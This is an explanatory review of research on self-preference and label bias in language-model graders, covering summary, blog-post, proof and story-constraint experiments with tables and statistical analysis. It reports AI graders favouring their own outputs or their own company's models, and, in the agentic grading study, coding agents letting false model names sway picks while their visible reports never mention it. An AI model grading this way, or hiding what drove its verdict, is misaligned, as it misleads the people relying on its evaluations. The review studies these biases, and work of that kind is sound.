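The researchers took 1,000 news articles from each of two datasets, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail. Each article came with a human-written summary, and each of the three models wrote its own in the same format, one sentence for XSUM and three or four short lines for CNN/DailyMail. The researchers then showed each model its own summary next to one from another source. They asked in one prompt which summary it preferred, and in another which one it had written.

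The score is the probability that the model gave to its own summary, averaged over both orders of presentation. A score of 0.5 means that the model did not favour its own summary. Averaging was necessary because reversing the order changed GPT-4's choice in 25% of cases, GPT-3.5's in 58% and Llama 2's in 89%.

| Model | Recognition, XSUM | Preference, XSUM | Recognition, CNN/DailyMail | Preference, CNN/DailyMail |
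|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Llama 2 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Only GPT-4 was good at recognising its own summaries, with an overall accuracy of 73.5%. It also favoured its own summaries more than the other models favoured theirs. GPT-3.5 favoured its own summaries on XSUM but not on CNN/DailyMail. Llama 2 chose the same position in nearly every CNN/DailyMail pair, so although its verdicts look neutral, they show almost nothing about which summaries it preferred.

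Recognition also depends on the task. When asked about one summary at a time, GPT-4 nearly always answered that it hadn't written the summary, even when it had. The paper cites an earlier test with ten-sentence fables, in which GPT-4 identified its own text less than half the time and GPT-3.5 did better.

GPT-4 may have preferred its own summaries because they were better. To check, Panickssery and colleagues hired 20 annotators, who preferred GPT-4's summaries to GPT-3.5's 57% of the time and to Llama 2's 63% of the time. The researchers concluded that GPT-4's self-preference was out of proportion to the difference in quality. The comparison is not exact, because GPT-4's scores in the table also include comparisons with summaries written by people, which the annotators did not judge. All three models favoured their own summaries most strongly over the ones people wrote.

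They also point out that when two models judge each other's summaries, their self-preference scores add up to more than 1. Suppose GPT-4 gives its own summaries 0.7 against GPT-3.5's, and GPT-3.5 gives its own 0.5 against GPT-4's. The total is 1.2. If the two graders agreed about quality, it would be exactly 1. So for at least some articles, each model prefers its own summary. But this could happen without either model recognising its own writing, since a model that favours short sentences, for example, will probably both write them and choose them.

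### Training GPT-3.5 to recognise itself

To test whether recognition causes preference, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to change how well they recognised their own summaries. They trained each model on pairs of summaries from 500 articles to give the number of the summary it had written, then tested it on 500 other articles. They report that both models exceeded 90% accuracy. The detailed scores fit this for GPT-3.5, but Llama 2's recognition score after training on 500 examples was at most 0.79.

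They also trained copies of the models on control tasks, such as picking the longer summary or the one with more vowels, to check whether training in general, rather than recognition, raised self-preference. The table shows some of the results for GPT-3.5.

| Training | Recognition, XSUM | Preference, XSUM | Recognition, CNN/DailyMail | Preference, CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
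| Recognise own summary, XSUM | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Recognise own summary, CNN/DailyMail | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Pick the longer summary, CNN/DailyMail | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Count vowels, CNN/DailyMail | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Always answer "1", XSUM | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The two scores rose and fell together in a nearly linear relationship. Training on one dataset also raised both scores on the other dataset. The researchers ruled out the possibility that training had made the models' summaries easier to recognise by improving them, because graders slightly preferred the summaries from before the training, giving the new ones an average of 0.46.

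The linear relationship between recognition and preference scores does not prove that recognition causes preference. The length training lowered GPT-3.5's recognition score on CNN/DailyMail to 0.17 and its preference score to 0.19, perhaps because the model had learned to pick the longer summary whichever question it was asked. This is plausible because the two prompts are nearly identical. Each shows an article and two summaries, and asks for "1" or "2". A model trained to give the number of its own summary might likewise keep giving it when asked which summary it prefers. The two scores would then agree because the model had stopped distinguishing the questions.

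Panickssery and colleagues say that their experiments support the causal hypothesis but do not fully validate it. They add that it is hard to decide what counts as a rival explanation. If a model recognises its summaries by their length, for example, length is part of how recognition works. They suggest paraphrasing the summaries so that a model no longer recognises them, then checking whether its preference disappears.

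### Exchanging the source labels

The researchers also tested prompts that named the sources. They added a note in parentheses after each summary saying whose it was, either correctly or with the two sources swapped. The model's scores still favoured the summary it had actually written.

| Model | Dataset | No labels | Correct labels | Exchanged labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | XSUM | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
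| GPT-3.5 | XSUM | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| Llama 2 | XSUM | 0.51 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4 | CNN/DailyMail | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| GPT-3.5 | CNN/DailyMail | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Llama 2 | CNN/DailyMail | 0.51 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

On XSUM, swapping the labels reversed both GPT models' preferences. GPT-4 gave its own summary only 0.32 when it carried the other source's label, so it preferred the summary wrongly labelled as its own. GPT-3.5 did the same by a small margin. On CNN/DailyMail, the labels made little difference. GPT-4 still preferred its own text, and GPT-3.5 still preferred the other text.

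Swapping the labels had no effect on Llama 2. Its scores were much higher with either set of labels than without labels, and the paper does not explain why.

On XSUM, correct labels raised GPT-4's score by about 0.02, while exchanged labels lowered it by nearly 0.4. This would make sense if GPT-4 already recognised most of its summaries, because a correct label would then add little information. But the experiment can't establish that it did. A grader can follow labels without being able to recognise its own text when it is unlabelled, and it may be responding to the reputation of the names rather than to which one is its own.

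### Familiar text

A grader could also favour its own writing simply because that writing is familiar. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) tested this idea in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, using Chatbot Arena conversations that had human votes.

One study measured self-preference in eight models. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they had preferred its answer to a rival's, but only 42.5% of the time when they had preferred the rival's. This gap of 52 percentage points was the largest of the eight. In one example, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-3.5 listed some, while GPT-4 began by explaining that it could not see the objects around the user. People preferred GPT-3.5's direct answer, but GPT-4 preferred its own.

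However, a large gap can arise without any bias. Suppose GPT-4's answer is really better in 90 of 100 pairs, and people vote for the better answer nine times out of ten:

| | Votes for GPT-4 | Votes for the rival |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's answer is better (90 pairs) | 81 | 9 |
| The rival's answer is better (10 pairs) | 1 | 9 |

A perfect grader would agree with 81 of the 82 votes for GPT-4, or 99%, but with only 9 of the 18 votes for the rival, or 50%, a gap of 49 points without any grading mistakes. The real votes were similarly one-sided, with 1,960 for GPT-4's answers and 278 against, so the 52-point gap is weak evidence of self-preference.

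To measure familiarity, Wataoka and colleagues used perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text predictable. If the model gives the n tokens (words or parts of words) of a text the probabilities p_1 to p_n, then:

perplexity = exp(−(ln p_1 + … + ln p_n) / n)

Perplexity measures how unpredictable a model finds a text, and models tend to have lower perplexity on their own writing. Four of the six models tested favoured low-perplexity answers more than people did, and did so about equally whether or not they had written them. Graders may therefore favour their own answers because they find the text predictable, without needing to recognise it as their own. But the researchers could not obtain perplexities from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, so they could not test this explanation on the model that favoured its own answers most.

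*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that familiarity did not fully explain self-preference. It measured self-preference as a ratio, where values above 1 indicate bias. Among the quarter of outputs most predictable to each grader, the ratio was still 1.48 on programming problems but only 1.03 on medical conversations. On the programming problems, it rose to 1.88 for outputs that the grader identified as its own, which fits recognition better than familiarity.

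### When the grader's answer really is better

Two papers from 2025 tried to separate self-preference from quality. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, used the combined verdict of three other models as a measure of quality. Their score for self-preference is:

self-preference = win rate the grader gives itself − win rate the three models give it

Qwen2.5-72B gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3% against those of Llama-3.1-70B, while Llama gave Qwen's answers 50.0%. Three outside models gave Qwen's answers 54.5%, so Qwen, if anything, underrated itself. On a sample of 100 questions, the three models' verdict matched that of human annotators 74% of the time.

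Small models had much higher scores than large ones, with 41.7 points for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 2.1 for Qwen2.5-14B. But a weak grader can score high on this measure by guessing. If its answers deserve to win 10% of the time and it picks winners at random, it will pick its own answers 50% of the time and score 40 points.

The researchers also had another model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrite both answers in the same style, a test close to the one Panickssery and colleagues had suggested. The self-preference of the base version of Llama-3.1-8B then fell from 18.7 points to 7.2. Style therefore seems to account for part of the bias, whether because the grader recognises its own style or because it favours that style.

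In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used mathematics, general knowledge and programming questions with checkable answers, so they did not need a judge to assess quality. Eleven graders compared their own answers with those of seven other models, with each pair shown in both orders.

When strong models preferred their own answers, those answers were usually better. On mathematics, when Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer and only one of the two was correct, its own was correct 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the rival's was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time. Stronger models gave fewer wrong answers, but when they did, they tended to choose their own answers more often. Writing out a long chain of reasoning before the verdict reduced this tendency.

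### Another model's wrong answer

A grader that chooses its own wrong answer over a correct one may be unable to tell which is correct, rather than biased towards its own writing. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that the grader has already got these questions wrong, so it might choose another model's wrong answer just as often.

They therefore added a control. For each question that the grader had got wrong, they replaced its answer with a wrong answer from a different model and had it compare that with the same rival answer. Self-preference is then the difference:

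self-preference = P(grader chooses its own wrong answer) − P(grader chooses another model's wrong answer)

If a grader chooses its own wrong answers 50% of the time and other models' wrong answers 45% of the time, only the 5-point difference can count as self-preference.

Applying this control to four earlier sets of experiments, covering 37,448 comparisons, removed an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference. About half of the results lost statistical significance. The table shows a few of the results. On open-ended tasks, "wrong" means that other models had judged the answer inferior.

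| Task | Grader | Chose its own wrong answer | Left after the control | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 points | 1,476 |
| AlpacaEval | Qwen2.5-32B | 22.3% | 11.9 points | 873 |
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-72B | 54.1% | 20.0 points | 20 |
| General knowledge | Llama-3.3-70B | 65.4% | 23.3 points | 58 |
| XSUM summaries | GPT-4 | 47.2% | −22.8 points | 104 |
| CNN/DailyMail summaries | GPT-4 | 49.2% | −17.8 points | 59 |

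The smallest Qwen model chose inferior answers about half the time, whether they were its own or another model's, as it would have by guessing. This suggests that its high score in *Beyond the Surface* reflected poor judgment more than self-preference. Some larger models still showed a clear bias. The control also weakened the case for long reasoning as a remedy, because the effect of reasoning became inconsistent and some Qwen models showed more self-preference when they used it.

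The rerun of the news summaries is harder to interpret. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 seemed to disfavour their own work by about 18 to 23 points. But these figures imply that GPT-4 chose the other models' supposedly inferior summaries 67% to 70% of the time. GPT-5 had decided which summaries were inferior, and GPT-4 may have disagreed with it. The test also covers only GPT-4's inferior summaries, so it doesn't show whether GPT-4 favours itself when two summaries are equally good.

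The control could also remove some real bias. If a grader favours familiar text in general, it may favour wrong answers from models that write like it, and subtracting those verdicts would hide part of the effect. Roytburg and colleagues acknowledge that a replacement answer may be better or worse than the original, although their results held up under two other ways of choosing replacements. They also say they do not dispute that self-preference exists. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) gives a similar account of the research, in which most reported self-preference may come from flaws in measurement and the cause of the rest is still disputed.

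### Newer graders

Experiments with newer models have given conflicting results on how common self-preference is. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 models on pairs of answers that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored within a quarter of a point of each other on a 10-point scale. They counted how often a grader chose its own answer in both orders, then subtracted how often it chose a given answer in both orders when other models had written the pair.

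Eight graders favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer in 74% of pairs, against a baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19%, against a baseline of 42%. The bias fell by an average of 31.5% when graders compared relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity separately and the majority of those comparisons decided the result.

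These results depend on GPT-5 and Gemini scoring the answers fairly. If they overrated Claude's answers, Claude would seem to underrate itself. The baseline also does not fully remove the influence of style. A grader that favours long answers and writes them would choose its own more often than the baseline, even if it would rate the same answers just as highly coming from another model.

Another approach is to compare how different graders rank the same answer. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (November 2026) did this with eight graders on medical questions. Each grader ranked its own answer higher than the other graders ranked it, by an average of 1.22 places. The difference ranged from 0.32 to 2.94 places and was largest for the two GPT models.

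The result again depended on the measure. Terra, one of the GPT models, had the most negative bias when the researchers compared raw scores, yet it ranked its own answer above 93.7% of its competitors. A strict grader can give its own answer a low score and still rank it first if it scores the others even lower. Using ranks avoids this problem, but we still can't tell whether a grader favours an answer because the grader wrote it or because it fits the grader's standards for a good answer.

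### Preference for the grader's own family

A grader may also favour models from the same developer. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) provides expert marks to check this against. Eleven models attempted each of the six proof problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad four times, and two experts marked every solution. Three models then graded the same solutions, using the marking scheme and a correct proof.

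The best grader was OpenAI's o4-mini, but it scored OpenAI's models much more generously than others. The experts gave o1-pro 1.2 points out of 42, and o4-mini gave it 12.8. For Claude 3.7, the scores were 1.5 and 2.0. On average, o4-mini's scores exceeded the experts' by 8.5 points for the four OpenAI models and by 2.8 for the other seven. Using a statistical test, the researchers estimated that its bias gave OpenAI models 41.3% more points.

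Graders do not always favour models from their own family. In the same test, OpenAI's o3-mini gave OpenAI models 3.7% fewer points, although it greatly overrated nearly every model. Claude 3.7, from a different company, gave them 8.1% more. The study does not show why o4-mini was biased. It may have favoured the style of these proofs, or it may have missed the kinds of gaps that related models tend to leave. For example, the experts noted that o3-mini often called essential steps "trivial" without proving them.

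In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) studied family preference more systematically, using 9,312 judgments by four families of open models from 2024. Each family graded pairs of answers from all four families, in both orders, but no grader judged its own text. The table shows the average share of support for each family's answers, counting a win as 1 and a tie as half.

| Family | From its own family's grader | From the other three graders | Difference |
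|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 points |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 points |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 points |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 points |

Comparing different graders on the same answers removes the effect of answer quality. The Yi grader gave Yi's answers about half of the available support, while the other graders gave them only 42.1%, so Yi's grader favoured its own family as much as Qwen's did. Qwen's grader looks more biased when considered alone only because Qwen's answers were better.

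Two further checks suggest that quality alone does not explain the difference. On pairs where two human annotators had agreed, adding their verdict to the statistical model did not weaken the family effect. The effect also appeared when the grading was repeated with smaller models from each family.

Familiarity seems to matter. Answers from the grader's own family had a perplexity of about 2, compared with about 4 for the rest. Accounting for this difference reduced the estimated family effect by 61%, but the remaining preference was still significant. Awuni and colleagues warn against reading the 61% as the share of the effect that familiarity causes, because the same property could make an answer both more predictable and more appealing to a grader.

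The measured preference is probably also too low, because the graders reversed their choice in 55.4% of pairs when the order changed, and the researchers counted every reversal as a tie, which pulls the scores towards 50%. Among the pairs with consistent verdicts, the average difference was 21 points instead of 6.7, although these pairs are not a representative sample. Even a difference of 6.7 points could affect a leaderboard. In a snapshot of AlpacaEval 2.0, eight of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten were smaller than that.

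## Grading under true and false model names

A name in the prompt gives the grader another clue to the author besides the style. Its effect can vary a lot. Swapping the source labels on GPT-4's news summaries reversed GPT-4's preference on one dataset and hardly changed it on the other. Two later experiments measured the effect using the names of well-known models, one with blog posts and the other with files of answers that coding agents had to grade.

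### Blog posts under borrowed names

Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, had ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each write a post of about 200 words for ten titles. The same three models then graded all 30 posts, first without names and then under three sets of names:

| Set of names | ChatGPT's posts | Gemini's posts | Claude's posts |
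|---|---|---|---|
| True | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
| False, first set | Gemini | Claude | ChatGPT |
| False, second set | Claude | ChatGPT | Gemini |

For each title, the graders voted for the best post. They also rated every post from 0 to 10 for coherence, informativeness and conciseness, and the researchers converted these ratings to percentages. The next table shows the share of its votes that each grader gave to its own posts.

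| Grader | No names | True name | False name |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 50.0% | 44.7% | 25.8% as "Gemini" |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.3% | 11.3% | 51.4% as "Claude" |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.7% | 60.0% | 54.2% as "ChatGPT", 18.5% as "Gemini" |

The name "Gemini" reduced a post's votes from all three graders, including Gemini itself, while "Claude" generally increased them. Under the true names, every grader gave Claude's posts between 54% and 60% of its votes. Without names, ChatGPT and Claude gave Gemini's posts only 7% to 12% of their votes. Under the true name, ChatGPT gave them 1.3% and Claude gave them none. Changing the names shifted the share of votes an author received from a grader by up to 50 percentage points.

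In the table, under the first set of false names, Claude gave 54.2% of its votes to posts labelled "ChatGPT", and Gemini gave most of its votes to posts labelled "Claude". Each grader had written the posts it favoured, but they carried another model's name. These votes don't fit Saraf and colleagues' statement that the graders favoured the posts they believed to be their own.

The votes also don't isolate the effect of any single name, because all the names changed together. When Claude's posts were labeled "Gemini", ChatGPT's posts were labeled "Claude". The fall in Claude's votes for its own posts, from 60.0% to 18.5%, therefore combines a penalty for the name "Gemini" with a bonus for the name "Claude".

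The quality ratings moved much less, by up to 12 percentage points, or 1.2 points on the original scale. Informativeness ratings changed most, and conciseness ratings hardly changed. A small bonus for a name, like one for position, can reverse a close vote while barely changing the ratings, so the larger shift in votes doesn't necessarily mean that voting is more biased than rating.

Ten titles are a small sample. A share such as 45.3% can't come from ten votes, so the graders must have voted repeatedly on the same titles. The paper doesn't give how many times they voted or the order in which the posts appeared. If the order stayed the same or was random each time, a constant position bias would cancel out in a comparison between two sets of names.

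### Style and reputation

True and false names also differ in whether they match the answer's style, and a grader that recognises the style may discount a name that doesn't match. Very little text may be needed to identify an author. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, a simple classifier identified which of ten models had made a set of selections 50.7% of the time, compared with about 10% by chance.

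When Claude votes for posts labelled "Claude", it may be favouring itself or responding to Claude's reputation for writing well. Gemini preferred Claude's name to its own, which suggests it was responding to reputation. Researchers can separate the two explanations by using labels that name no model, such as "your own".

*Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026) avoided the problem of style by using four documents that Popov had written without AI. Three recent models scored each document 152 times under each of six filenames, such as "Document_from_Claude.md". The table shows the average effects on a scale from 0 to 10.

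| Grader | Own company's model named, compared with a rival's | Rival's model named, compared with no name |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.04 | −0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −0.10 | +0.28 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | +0.05 | −0.18 |

On average, none of the graders strongly preferred its own company's name, but these averages combine larger effects in opposite directions. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored an economics exam answer 0.75 points higher with Claude's name than with a rival's, and a book excerpt 0.56 points lower.

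Popov concludes that these effects are smaller than those in the blog experiment. However, Popov's figures of 0.1 to 0.2 points are averages, while the blog's figure of 12 percentage points, or 1.2 points on Popov's scale, was a maximum. Popov's largest difference between two filenames on a single document was 0.85 points, which is not so far from 1.2.

How the grader receives the name can also matter. In a small additional test with the exam answer, Claude's name raised the average score Sonnet gave by 0.69 points when the text and filename were part of the prompt, but lowered it by 0.28 points when Sonnet opened an uploaded file instead. The test used only one document and one grader, so it is weak evidence about files in general, but it shows that a result from one set-up may not hold in another.

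### Famous names from 2023 to 2026

Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, had models compare answers to 50 questions in both orders. GPT-4 preferred its own answers in 78% of cases when the answers had anonymous labels such as "System Star", but in 6% when they had the models' real names. For ChatGPT, the figure fell from 58% to 17%.

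GPT-4's self-preference fell when it saw the models' real names, but its position bias became much worse. It chose the same position in both orders for 23% of the pairs with anonymous labels and 79% with real names. With real names, it could therefore have chosen the same answer twice in at most 21% of the pairs. Koo and colleagues suggest that the increase in position bias may explain the fall in self-preference.

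Newer graders are less affected by model names. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, took 439 questions, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. They put the name of a strong model, such as Claude Opus 5.5, on the rejected answer and the name of a weak model, such as Mistral-7B, on the preferred one. They then measured the share of verdicts that changed and subtracted the share that changed when they sent the original prompt again. They called the result a bias only if its 95% interval lay entirely above 5%.

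By this rule, the names biased three of eight decision models but none of the five language models from 2026. One decision model, Tev1 4B, changed its verdict on about 21% of the pairs, although it always gave the same verdict when the original prompt was repeated.

The prompt for all the graders included an instruction not to favour certain names, which may have helped. One answer in each pair was also better than the other, so a slight preference for a name was less likely to decide the verdict.

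### Four names for one author

*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) tested graders on answers that differed little in quality because the same model had written them all. The paper is about cases in which a model's values influence its answers against the user's wishes. Its "Agentic Grading" test used Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.4. Both are coding agents, which can open files, run commands and save results.

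Each agent received a spreadsheet with ten questions and four answers to each, and had to pick the best answer to every question and save its choices in a new file. Claude Haiku 4.5 had written all the answers, but the researchers labeled them with the names of four other models: "claude-opus-3", "claude-haiku-3.5", "gpt-4o" and "gpt-4o-mini". For every question, they assigned the four names at random and shuffled the rows. Each agent received 250 such files, or 2,500 questions, from each of two datasets. One contained everyday requests, such as writing a simile with the words "cat" and "cloud", and the other contained university-level proofs.

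Both agents picked an answer more often when it was labeled "claude-opus-3" or "gpt-4o", the two more capable models. They also preferred names from their own company, but less strongly. On the proofs, Claude Code chose "claude-opus-3" 37% of the time and "gpt-4o" 26%, which leaves 37% for the two smaller models together. Codex preferred "gpt-4o" to "claude-opus-3" on the everyday requests but picked them equally often on the proofs.

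Because the names were assigned at random, each one appears on good answers about as often as the others over many questions. A grader that ignored the names would therefore pick each one about 25% of the time, and with 2,500 questions, chance would typically move that share by only about 1 percentage point. Claude Code picked "claude-opus-3" 12 points above 25% and "gpt-4o" 1 point above. So on at least roughly 13% of the proof questions, it must have picked a different answer than it would have without the names.

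But the shuffled names are still in the file, so the grader can still use them. An answer has a better chance when it is randomly given the name "claude-opus-3" than when it is given "gpt-4o-mini". Grading each question many times with new draws would even out this advantage, as swapping the letters A and B does, but grading a file only once would not. In an ordinary benchmark file, where the names are true, a famous model would benefit from its name on every question.

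### Whether a name is fair evidence

One could defend the agents by arguing that a name is useful information. Stronger models do write better answers on average, and a subtle gap in a proof is easy to miss. A grader that is unsure of its own reading could reasonably give some weight to the author's record:

estimate = w × (quality the grader sees in the answer) + (1 − w) × (the author's usual quality)

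w should be smaller when the grader has less confidence in its reading. This can be a sensible way to choose for someone who only wants the proof most likely to be correct. The experiment used false names, which the agents had no way to detect.

But a grade is supposed to measure the answer. Suppose a developer improves a model so that its answers deserve 7 out of 10 instead of 5. If the grader gives the answer a weight of w = 0.8 and the old reputation the remaining 0.2, the model's average score will be 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 5 = 6.6. More questions will average out random grading errors but will not correct this one. If the reputation is accurate, using it does not distort the average, but there is little need for the benchmark. A grader that uses names is therefore least reliable when a model is better or worse than its reputation, which is what a benchmark should detect.

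Reputation may not explain the agents' preference for their own company's models either. Betley and colleagues asked the two underlying models to rate how well each of the four named models would do on each kind of task. Both rated the larger models above the smaller ones, in line with the agents' picks. But for everyday requests, Claude Opus 4.7 rated "gpt-4o" above "claude-opus-3" and still picked "claude-opus-3" more often. GPT-5.4 rated "claude-opus-3" slightly higher but picked "gpt-4o" more often.

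On the proofs, Claude's ratings did match its picks, so the gap between 37% and 26% could reflect a belief that Claude Opus 3 is better at proofs. The everyday requests are better evidence of company preference, but even that evidence is limited, because the models gave their ratings without reasoning first, whereas the agents reasoned at length while grading. A third agent, based on Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Max, also favoured the Anthropic names on both datasets, although none of the four names belonged to Alibaba. Betley and colleagues conclude only that company preference may explain part of the result.

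### Asking for fairness or removing the names

The researchers also tried two instructions on the everyday requests. With the milder one, to "load only the columns appropriate for a fair, objective assessment of answer quality", Claude Code picked all four names about equally often, but Codex remained biased. The stricter one, to load only the columns with the questions and answers, removed the bias in both agents.

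The strict instruction tells the agent not to read the names at all, and Claude Code may have understood the mild one in the same way. Neither asks the agent to read the names and then disregard them, so the experiment supports keeping names away from the grader more than it supports appeals to fairness. Betley and colleagues note that models in earlier research remained biased by information they had been told to ignore. Deleting the column of names before handing over the file is safest, because it does not depend on the agent following an instruction.

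*When Identity Skews Debate* (2025) found a similar bias in debates between models, where each model reads the others' answers and may revise its own. Models often switched to another model's answer because of who had written it, sometimes abandoning a correct answer. Hiding who wrote each answer eliminated this bias.

A user could not have discovered the problem from the agents' messages. Betley and colleagues had another Claude model check the visible text from 1,500 grading runs, 500 for each of the three agents. It found no run in which the agent mentioned a possible bias or said it had used the names to decide. One Codex agent, for example, reported only that it had picked the strongest proofs. The check did not cover the agents' private reasoning or the commands they ran, which may have mentioned the names.

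Removing model names leaves in place any bias that comes from the writing itself. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* repeated part of its medical test with the names of all eight models visible. On the same 200 questions, graders placed their own answers an average of 1.24 ranks too high without names and 1.15 ranks too high with them, so showing the names reduced self-preference only slightly.

Popov found a similar pattern in a second experiment with 90 texts written by models from the three companies. When the texts carried no model name, Gemini 4 Argon scored those from its own family 0.55 points higher than expected from its general strictness and the quality of the texts. Putting Gemini's name on those texts instead of a rival's added another 0.16 points. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the figures were 0.34 and 0.02. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored its own family's texts 0.28 points lower than expected, and its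 family's name made no clear difference.

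## Grading under "your own", "another model", "human" and nationality labels

The label "your own" does not name a model, so a model's reputation cannot explain its effect. Labels such as "a human author" or "a person from China" instead test whether a grader treats whole groups of authors differently.

### Story ideas instead of stories

In August 2026, *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* reported an experiment that kept the models' writing style out of the test. Ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, received a list of 200 story constraints, each a ready-made sentence describing an event, a character, a setting or a style. Each model picked the 20 constraints it considered most useful for one story, without writing the story, and did this 30 times. The same ten models then graded the 300 sets of constraints.

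All the models chose from the same sentences, so a set reflects its model's preferences but not its phrasing. Two of GPT-5.5's sets shared about 11 constraints on average, compared with 2 for two random sets. Mistral Large 3 was the least predictable, with fewer than 3 shared.

The graders scored each set from 1 to 7 on four criteria: originality, coherence, "dimensionality" (whether the constraints give one another meaning) and "tellability" (whether the story would have a point).

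### Why self-preference disappeared

In the first stage, each model graded every set three times without labels, for a total of 9,000 gradings. Seven of the ten models gave their own sets a higher average score than they gave the other sets. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, followed by GPT-5.5 at 0.86. But Grok 4.3 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored their own sets lower than the rest, by 0.67 and 0.90 points respectively.

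Nearly all the graders liked the sets chosen by Kimi and GPT-5.5, so those two may simply have chosen well. To allow for this, the researchers fitted a regression:

score = average + s × own + leniency of the grader + quality of the selector + quality of the set

Here "own" is 1 if the grader chose the set itself and 0 otherwise, so s is the self-preference that remains after accounting for the other terms. Suppose the average score is 4.5, a grader is half a point stricter than most, and the sets it chose are one point better than most. Without self-preference, the regression predicts that the grader will give its own sets 5.0. If the grader gives them 5.2, only the extra 0.2 counts as self-preference.

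With all ten graders, s was 0.18 points (95% interval 0.13 to 0.23). The researchers then excluded Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, whose scores had barely varied. On every criterion, at least 81% of each model's scores fell on two neighbouring numbers. Without these two graders, s was 0.003 (interval −0.05 to 0.06).

These two graders probably made such a difference because the others rated their sets poorly, while they gave their own sets almost the same scores as everyone else's. If a model's sets are one point worse than average, the regression predicts that the model will score them one point lower. A grader that gives nearly everything 5.5 won't, so it appears to favour itself by a point. In earlier tests of self-preference, small models that guessed at random appeared to favour themselves for a similar reason.

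The result depends on leaving out two graders, so the researchers also analysed all ten and allowed s to differ between them. The average was still 0.18, but its interval now ran from −0.08 to 0.44, which includes zero. The standard deviation between graders was 0.41 points. The experiment found no self-preference shared by the graders, but a particular grader could still have a sizeable bias in either direction.

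The researchers also see this as evidence against the theory that graders favour familiar text, because a model's typical choices should be the most familiar to it. But the theory is mainly about predictable wording, and every model's wording here came from the same list, so the blind stage provides little evidence about whether familiarity matters in prose.

### The same sets under two labels

For the second stage, the researchers found 40 pairs of sets for each grader. Each pair had one set chosen by the grader and one chosen by another model. The grader's blind scores for the two sets could differ by at most 0.25 points on average and 1 point on any criterion.

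The grader then scored each set separately, three times under the label "your own selection" and three times under a label attributing it to "another language model". Half of the labels were false. With 400 pairs, two sets per pair, two labels and three repeats, there were 4,800 gradings. The table shows the average scores.

| Who chose the set | Labelled as the grader's own | Labelled as another model's |
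|---|---|---|
| The grader | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label changed the score by about 0.43 points, while the true source made almost no difference. The two sets in a pair had differed by at most 0.25 points, so the label could reverse their order.

All ten graders gave higher scores to sets labelled as their own. The gap between the two labels ranged from 0.19 points for Llama 4 Maverick to 0.65 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which had marked its own sets down when it graded blind. Comparing the labelled scores with the blind ones shows whether a grader raised its score for one label or lowered it for the other. The table shows five of the ten graders.

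| Grader | Change when labelled as its own | Change when labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.30 | −0.34 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | +0.13 | −0.52 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.28 | −0.02 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.02 | −0.34 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.19 | −0.38 |

Six graders raised their scores for sets labelled as their own and lowered them for sets labelled as another model's, as Gemini did. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores for their "own" sets, while GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for sets labelled as another model's. Testing only whether GPT-5.5 inflated scores for sets labelled as its own would therefore have missed its bias.

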